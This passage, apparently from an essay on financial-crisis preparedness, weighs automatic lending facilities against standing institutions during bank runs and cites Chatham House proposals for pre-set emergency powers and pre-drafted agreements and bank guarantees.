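Unlike a fallback, better institutions are useful on ordinary days, keep their staff in practice, and have someone the public can hold responsible for their decisions. But they are still slow when a run starts at night or officials disagree. An automatic lending facility is most useful in the hours before people are ready to act, and what happens after that depends on those people. In the Silicon Valley Bank example, the facility gave officials less than a day.

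Chatham House recommends preparing emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions set in advance and are subject to judicial limits, public scrutiny and transparency. It also wants governments to draft international agreements before they need them. American-led negotiators drafted an agreement to phase down HFCs, greenhouse gases used in refrigeration, years before countries adopted it in 2016. A central bank could similarly draft a guarantee, a closure order and a public announcement for each large bank, so that officials would not have to write them after the facility had begun to lend.
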